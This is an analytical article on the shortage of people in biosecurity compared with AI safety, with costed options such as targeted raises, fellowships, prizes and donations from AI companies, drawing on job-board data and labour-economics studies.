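Researchers at Rethink Priorities dispute the claim that AI makes other work useless. They accept that AI may be the most important cause, but they think powerful AI is likely to arrive unevenly over a long period, which leaves time for other projects to produce results. Even someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should expect other work to keep its value in the other 90% of cases.

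They also doubt that intelligence alone will solve the other problems. A new treatment has to be manufactured, funded, allowed by law and accepted by the public before it saves anyone. HIV drugs work extremely well, yet political decisions in the US have dismantled much of the system that delivered them. An AI could design a perfect respirator in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to persuade a finance ministry to buy 50 million of them.

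If the prospect of capable AI makes pandemic work pointless, it could make much of today's AI safety research pointless too, since a future model might do that research better. If AI's effects are too unpredictable to plan around, people in AI safety can't be sure their own plans will help. A full-scale nuclear war would also make most other work irrelevant, but few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one.

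The researchers recall that Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that nuclear weapons would probably lead to the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government before the century ended. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional arms continued to matter. Even a brilliant person can be wrong about how completely a technology will change the world, but today's predictions about AI may still be right. AI has already changed more in a few years than many skeptics expected.

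AI may make some work on other risks more valuable. When few people knew how to make a biological weapon, controls on the ingredients added only a little protection. If AI supplies the knowledge, those controls may be one of the few obstacles left. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* describes an Anthropic trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with access to Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, scored 2.53 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. A high-scoring plan is still a long way from a weapon, but current models are much more capable than Claude Opus 4.

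Attackers may also benefit from AI before defenders do. Someone might use it to design a dangerous germ in weeks, while getting respirators to a country's essential workers takes months and improving the air in its buildings takes years. The fellowship's organizers expect a dangerous period of 3 to 15 years, after which AI and the industry it builds might protect everyone. If they are right, short timelines are a reason to start on biodefense immediately.

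A critic objected that all this was beside the point, because AI could deserve the next recruit by being much more important than other work, even if that work was still useful. The Rethink Priorities researchers replied that they had set out to answer a narrower question, and that comparing the fields overall was too large a task for one article. Their arguments are therefore good reasons not to abandon biosecurity, but they don't establish that it needs more people. To establish that, someone still has to choose numbers like those in the table.

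### Where AI recruits would otherwise have gone

Even if biosecurity has too few people, the pay and prestige of AI may not be the reason. Most people AI labs hire are programmers, salespeople and machine-learning researchers. Their other offers come mainly from technology companies and trading firms, so hiring them usually doesn't take anyone away from biosecurity.

The growth of AI safety research supports this. Safety's share of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify them. Known safety organizations or funders had backed 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available. Most of the growth therefore came from machine-learning researchers outside the established safety community, very few of whom would otherwise have worked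 on pandemic preparations such as stockpiling masks.

People in the effective altruism movement do seem to have moved between causes. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* attributes the growth of AI safety partly to newcomers drawn by its new prominence and partly to people and organizations that shifted effort from other causes. Rethink Priorities, for example, started a think tank on AI policy. It also describes the community as dividing its people and money more efficiently than before, which made badly neglected causes harder to find. These were impressions gathered from conversations, and Cotra evidently thinks biosecurity is still neglected.

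Even if few AI employees would otherwise have worked in biosecurity, losing them could still do a lot of damage to a field of 160 people. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If 1% of them would otherwise have worked full-time on catastrophic biological risk, biosecurity has lost 53 people to one company, a third as many as it has now. If the share is 0.1%, it has lost five. No public data can distinguish between these cases. The biologists who write tests and build safeguards for the AI labs are the most likely to have come from biosecurity, though many of them still work to prevent biological attacks.

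Bakerlee's figure describes a single moment, so it can't show whether biosecurity lost ground as pay at AI labs rose. He also offers an explanation for the field's size that has nothing to do with AI. Engineered pandemics fall between two professions, which could leave them neglected even if pay were equal everywhere. Public health experts have warned about pandemics for decades but have mostly treated engineered germs as someone else's job. Biodefense experts have worried about deliberate attacks, but many have focused on the weapons that armies once developed rather than on something that could spread around the world.

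### Junior jobs and routes into biosecurity

Another possible explanation is that biosecurity has few jobs for beginners. Job seekers often complain that employers in the field want a doctorate or years of experience. An engineering student who wanted to build better disease sensors reported that every suitable vacancy on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants. If that is typical, higher pay at nonprofits would mainly attract more applicants for the same jobs.

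A member of 80,000 Hours' staff checked the complaint against the biosecurity roles that its job board had listed in 2025:

| Experience level | Roles |
|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 |
| Entry-level or junior | 12 |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 |
| Junior or mid-level | 31 |
| Mid-level (5–9 years) | 73 |
| Mid-level or senior | 20 |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 |
| Several levels | 10 |

Of these 287 roles, 113, or 39%, were for people with less than five years' experience, and another 31 were open to both junior and mid-level people, so employers don't advertise mainly for experienced people. But only 44 roles, about 15%, were labeled as suitable for someone with no experience, across all the employers on the board in a year. The board must also define biosecurity more broadly than Bakerlee does, since it listed more roles in a year than he found people in the whole field.

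The young job seeker whose complaint prompted the check wasn't convinced. Many of the entry-level listings were part-time projects or forms for registering interest, and many of the junior ones also accepted senior candidates or required a higher degree. The job seeker estimated that a young person without a doctorate would have a realistic chance at no more than 5 to 10 of the board's entry-level jobs at any one time. Another reader pointed out that the labels describe what employers ask for, and that in a competitive field the people they hire may have much more experience. Comparing the listings with the résumés of the people hired would show whether they do.

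Funders, meanwhile, see more promising biosecurity projects than people to work on them, even though a job can attract 300 applicants. The most likely explanation is that funders are looking for different people from those who apply. Bakerlee thinks the field is short of people with the judgment and drive to take over a project and finish it with little supervision, and that they don't need a biology degree. A small organization can't easily train beginners to do this, so it can turn away hundreds of applicants and still have nobody to run its next project.

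AI safety also lacks experienced people to supervise newcomers, and its generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's needs. But it has many more fellowships than biosecurity in which beginners can gain experience. A graduate willing to work on either risk may choose AI simply because it offers her somewhere to start. Biosecurity has been adding fellowships, but secrecy about dangerous findings makes it harder to explain the work to newcomers.

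One person who wanted more people in biosecurity first blamed the shortage on the higher status of AI work and its value for a later career. Someone replied that there were few good ways to enter the field and no convincing public case that biosecurity work could prevent extinction. The first person agreed that poor recruitment, training and communication were probably the biggest cause. But they thought social pressure, much higher potential pay and the excitement of AI probably drew more people to AI than the stronger case that it could cause extinction. They said this was true of their own choices.

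## Ways to narrow the gap and what they cost

Donors who want more beginners in biosecurity can raise salaries, pay more people while they train, or try to make the work more prestigious. Fortunes made in AI could pay for all of this. It is easiest to estimate the cost of raises, because 80,000 Hours' job board gives a rough number of positions.

### The price of a $50,000 raise

In 2025 the board listed 113 biosecurity jobs for people with less than five years' experience. Adding $50,000 a year to each salary would cost $5.65 million, less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving has given biosecurity so far in 2026. The funder has made larger single grants. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, a grant list under its old name, Open Philanthropy, includes $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks for fellowships, policy work and general operations.

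The actual cost would be higher. A nonprofit that starts a new analyst on $150,000 can't easily keep paying her supervisor $140,000, so it would have to raise other salaries too. The 113 jobs are also only one year's vacancies. If employers fill that many every year and people stay for three years, three times as many people will eventually receive the higher pay.

| Who gets a raise | People | Cost per year | Share of $150 million |
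|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level and junior hires, $50,000 each | 113 | $5.65 million | 4% |
| The same, plus $25,000 for each of the other posts listed | 287 | $10 million | 7% |
| Everyone hired in a year, $50,000 each | 287 | $14.35 million | 10% |
| Everyone hired over three years, $50,000 each | 861 | $43 million | 29% |

The last row probably overstates the cost to donors, since some of the listings are part-time and others must come from universities, companies and governments that pay their own staff. Giving $50,000 to each of the roughly 160 people Chris Bakerlee counted in the field would cost $8 million. Payroll taxes and retirement contributions might add 10% to any of these figures.

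The UK AI Security Institute pays its technical allowance for scarce skills rather than to everyone in a grade, which limits knock-on raises for other staff. A biosecurity nonprofit could do the same for people who write software to analyze sequencing data, though their colleagues might resent it.

For the computational biology graduate, a raise from $100,000 to $150,000 would cut the gap in spending power between her two offers from $64,000 a year to about $35,000. In the simple model of career choice, with β and K both at 1, the share of undecided people like her who choose biosecurity would rise from 34% to 42%. Employers would gain eight recruits per 100 people but pay the extra $50,000 to all 42, so each added recruit would cost about $250,000 a year on top of the old $100,000 salary. If people respond more strongly to pay, with β at 2, that extra cost falls to about $120,000.

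### What happened with teachers and doctors

No funder seems to have tested targeted raises in biosecurity, but governments have often paid extra to fill shortages of particular teachers and doctors. From 2001 to 2004, North Carolina offered $1,800 a year to certified mathematics, science and special education teachers in secondary schools with many poor or low-scoring students. Clotfelter, Glennie and colleagues (2008) compared these teachers with teachers of other subjects and with teachers in schools that narrowly missed qualifying. The bonus cut turnover by about 17%, even though the state explained the eligibility rules poorly.

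Sims and Benhenda (2022) found a similar effect in England, where early-career mathematics and physics teachers in some areas got payments worth about 8% of their salary. They were 23% less likely to leave state schools in years when they were eligible for the payments. Keeping a teacher this way cost about a third less than training a replacement.

Raises did less to attract new people than to keep existing ones. Georgia started new mathematics and science teachers on the pay of more experienced colleagues. Bueno and Sass (2018) found that this reduced departures by 18% to 28%, but found no sign that it led more education students to specialize in those subjects or become teachers.

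If biosecurity works the same way, a raise will do more to keep a scientist with a few years' experience than to attract a student. AI labs also want to hire these experienced scientists. But the comparison has limits, because a mathematics teacher who quits rarely has an offer for three times her salary. A bonus of a few thousand dollars would hardly matter to a biologist with an offer from Anthropic.

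Loan repayment is another kind of targeted pay. Pathman, Konrad and colleagues (2004) surveyed American doctors who had agreed to work in underserved areas in return for state money, and similar doctors who had not. After four years, 71% of the first group were still in the same practice, compared with 61% of the second. After eight years, the figures were 55% and 52%. The doctors chose whether to sign up, so those who did may already have liked that kind of practice.

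About 93% of doctors who signed up near or after the end of their training completed their service, compared with only about 67% of those who accepted scholarships as students. A medical student has years to change her mind, and so does a biology student starting a doctorate.

An experiment with law students still gives a reason to pay early. New York University's law school used a lottery to assign students one of two kinds of aid meant to help graduates work in public interest law. Some students got free tuition, which they had to repay if they left such work. Others took out loans, which the school repaid for as long as they stayed in it. Field (2009) found that the students with free tuition were at least a third more likely to start in public interest law, although the two packages were worth about the same. Many people evidently dislike being in debt even when someone else will pay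 it off. However, these students had already shown an interest in public service, and there were only three years in which that interest could fade.

### More pay or more posts

A donor with $5.65 million could instead create about 40 new jobs at a full cost of $140,000 each. For the raises to do as much good, the 113 junior hires would have to be about 36% more useful than the people employers would have hired at the old salary.

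That is unlikely where a vacancy already attracts hundreds of applicants and several could do the work well. Donors are right to prefer more posts to higher pay there. But if a funder has a promising project and nobody able to run it, another job at the old salary may stay empty. Raising pay only for the few people who can lead such projects could cost much less than a general raise. Paying 20 of them an extra $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year.

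Raises can also increase employers' costs without adding anyone to the field. Goolsbee (1998) found that a large part of US government spending on research went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their number couldn't grow quickly. He estimated that ignoring this could make the spending look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. Biosecurity has an advantage because it can recruit programmers and engineers from much larger industries. But raises won't expand the field if its employers only compete for the same 160 people.

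If nonprofits raise salaries, AI labs could raise theirs too. Matching a $50,000 raise for 20 biologists would cost a lab $1 million a year, a very small part of its budget. Higher salaries would also leave a nonprofit with a larger payroll to cover if its main donor left, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it stopped funding nuclear policy.

Nuclear policy probably needs more jobs more than it needs higher salaries, because it already seems to have plenty of applicants. The junior biosecurity raises would cost $5.65 million, which would employ 67 nuclear policy analysts at a total cost of about $84,000 each. The funders' consortium awarded nearly that much, $5.4 million, in its first round. Higher pay might still help the field keep experienced analysts who could move to AI.

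Budgets limit hiring in government as well. The National Nuclear Security Administration has asked for fewer staff than it once estimated it would need, and higher pay can't fill jobs that aren't funded. McAllister also reports that more than half of the 62,000 people in the weapons complex have been at their site for less than five years. So the complex does attract recruits, and it may gain more from keeping them than from recruiting more.

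### Paying people while they switch

Someone who wants to change fields may need money for a few months before any employer will consider her. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* offers grants for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and similar steps. People at any career stage and in any country can apply with a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each. The funder tries to decide within six weeks. Its examples include a computational biologist who wants four months to learn how companies screen DNA orders, a plan that would suit the graduate well.

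The program favors people who couldn't get the money elsewhere, so it should waste little on those who would have switched anyway. It sets no limit on the number of grants, but it also covers AI and has absorbed an earlier scholarship that was only for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients, all of whom got their grants for work on AI.

One of the four, Bryce Cai, had cofounded a company that made computational biology tools easier to use. The grant covered his living expenses while he moved into AI safety. He then got an internship at SecureBio, where he built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and he now works there full-time, in the part of biosecurity closest to AI. He estimates that the grant sped up his move by several months, so he would probably have made it anyway. We can't tell from four success stories how many recipients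 took jobs elsewhere or went back to their old ones.

The Frontier Biodefense Fellowship is more clearly a route into biosecurity. Pivotal, best known for its AI safety fellowships, scheduled the first class for August 3 to October 2, 2026, in London. It offered at least 20 people a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 for the nine weeks, plus travel, help with accommodation, and weekday lunches and dinners. The stipend works out to £667 to £889 a week, compared with about £1,150 at LASR Labs, an AI safety program.

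Applicants didn't need a background in biology. Pivotal wanted both researchers and people who could run projects, which fits Bakerlee's view of what the field lacks. Strong projects could get up to two more months of funding. In its last AI safety class, Pivotal approved about 90% of requests for extensions.

The stipends for 20 people would total £120,000 to £160,000, about as much as four of the $50,000 raises. Housing, food, staff and office space would add a lot to that. Even so, a fellowship is a cheap way to find out whether 20 people are good at this work.

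The organizers acknowledge that the work may be less urgent than they think, because AI might help defenders before it gives attackers much help. They are also unsure whether they can find enough mentors for a large class in future years. The first class had 17 mentors, equal to about a tenth of the people Bakerlee counted in the whole field, and mentoring takes time away from their own projects.

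Fellows also need jobs when they finish. Few biosecurity vacancies are open to complete beginners, and several programs now prepare people for them. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes another paid program, which runs for eight weeks and covers biological risks that AI makes worse. Brown Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement* describes a one-year fellowship that starts in September 2026 and pays $30,000, which few people could live on without other income. If funders add fellowships faster than jobs, some fellows will still end up at AI labs.

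Money is available for more programs. Under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, its biosecurity team might support, for example, a fellowship at a top university to bring computational biologists into the field. When Coefficient Giving announced the call, it said the team wanted to "spend more and spend faster" and that people with exciting ideas were often too slow to ask for money.

### Making the work more admired

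Prizes are the obvious way to give a neglected subject more prestige, and there is some evidence that they attract people. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) compared scientific topics whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics that had no winner. Over the next five to ten years, the prizewinning topics gained 37% more entrants and kept 55% more of their scientists. Growth was stronger when the prize came with money, rewarded recent work and was specific to one discipline.

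A prize for the best new work in biodefense could meet all three conditions. But prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, so the prizes may not have caused all of this growth. A committee would also struggle to honor work that is too dangerous to publish.

Named fellowships can give people recognition earlier in their careers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security chose 25 of more than 270 applicants, or about 9%, for the 2026 class of its Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship (*Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*, 2025). That makes it selective, though less so than many AI safety fellowships. It is part-time and consists mainly of three workshops and other events, so fellows can keep their jobs. The fellowship is in its thirteenth year and may be well known among biosecurity professionals, but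 a student choosing her first job has probably never heard of it.

Prestigious organizations can make biosecurity more prestigious by supporting it. The Hertz Foundation, which supports doctoral students in science and engineering, held a biosecurity forum with the Federation of American Scientists in September 2025. Its *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities* now directs the foundation's community to fellowships in the field. MATS lets some of its fellows work on protective equipment and shelters against engineered germs, under Patel and Richards. A beginner there earns a credential that AI safety employers respect while learning about biodefense. She also spends her time among people who are applying to AI labs, so the fellowship could draw her towards either biosecurity or AI.

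Speakers may be the cheapest remedy. Porter and Serra (2020) sent two successful women who had majored in economics to talk to randomly chosen introductory classes at a Texas university. The share of women who went on to major in economics rose by 8 percentage points, from about 9%. The visits had no such effect on men, so the speakers may have worked because the women identified with them. If so, a young engineer who builds respirators might impress a student group more than a famous professor.

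Personal recommendations also seem to help. ERA has found that people are much more likely to apply when someone recommends the program to them, even if they already know about it. Pivotal offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a candidate it went on to accept. If friends and organizers mostly suggest AI fellowships to good programmers, a few well-placed people could change that at almost no cost by also suggesting fellowships on other risks.

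Career advisers could ask about a person's skills before telling her which risk is greatest. 80,000 Hours considers personal fit, but its ranking of problems is much more prominent. Nobody seems to have tested whether the order matters. An adviser could test this by randomly varying the order and checking a few years later where people work and how well they are doing. But personal fit is hard to judge at 22, and people can use it as an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

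None of these studies measured the choice between AI and biosecurity. It would be sensible to try the cheap remedies first and record who applies.

### Donations from AI companies and their staff

Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $119 billion at a share price of $88. As a small part of this pledge, Dario Amodei has already given 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the same price, those shares would be worth about $405 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has given biosecurity so far in 2026. But such funds can hold shares for years before any charity benefits.

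In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that staff donations would go largely to AI safety groups, political campaigns and global health charities. By then, employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, said the very rich often give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through.

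Gifts to biosecurity from the companies and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, are easier to trace:

| Giver | Recipient | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio's detection team | $17.2 million | Grant |
| OpenAI | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Computing and model credits |
| Anthropic | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |
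| OpenAI | NTI, for biosecurity | A share of $1 million among 14 groups | Grant, plus up to $1 million in credits |

The largest amounts are not cash. The UK lab is a planned nonprofit that will use AI to find new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that only the government's £100 million is money the lab can spend as it likes, and the announcement didn't specify a period. A nonprofit can use credits to cover computing costs, but not to pay an analyst.

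The lab could still become an important employer. If the government's funding lasted five years and half of it went on staff costing £120,000 each, the money would pay for about 80 people, half as many as Bakerlee counted worldwide. The government plans to run the lab like the AI Security Institute. If it copies the institute's pay too, a biologist who can program might earn far more there than at the UK Health Security Agency, and her friends in AI would recognize where she works.

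The graduate would benefit most directly from the SecureBio grant. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, over a year the money should cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and extend nasal swab testing to three more cities. Much of the work involves transport, automation and data processing, so there may be more for a programmer to do. But the lab could already have processed more samples if not for the cost of supplies, so part of the grant will go on materials rather than jobs.

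The grant also supports early warning through sequencing, which the field's main funder, Coefficient Giving, lists outside its core priorities. Coefficient Giving has supported SecureBio's detection work in the past, but it is much less likely to fund new proposals in this area. A second large donor can therefore keep a useful project going when the first prioritizes other work.

The drawback is a possible conflict of interest, because another team at SecureBio tests OpenAI's models. The teams have separate leaders and budgets, and SecureBio says the grant places no limits on what any part of the organization can publish. In April, while the grant was pending, the testing team published a critical assessment of GPT-5.5. That is encouraging, but a nonprofit hoping for another $17 million could soften its criticism without anyone asking it to. AI companies might also use such gifts to deflect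 pressure to make their models safer.

More funding may be coming. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing over $130 million in grants across four areas, including protection against engineered pandemics. For comparison, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health*, seven times the SecureBio grant. Most of that data has little to do with catastrophic risk, though it may lead to new medicines.

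Nuclear arms control seems to have received no publicly announced gift of this kind. OpenAI gave a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but for work on biology. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* describes a project to help experts in different countries share information about biological threats from AI. If the $1 million were split equally among the recipients, the Initiative would get about $71,000, enough for one junior analyst's salary.

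The largest potential source of money is a fund that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and the board can add more as the company grows. At $88 a share, the stake would be worth about $75 billion. The main use Anthropic has suggested so far is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The proposals that nuclear funders found promising but couldn't pay for would cost about $63 million, less than a thousandth of the fund.
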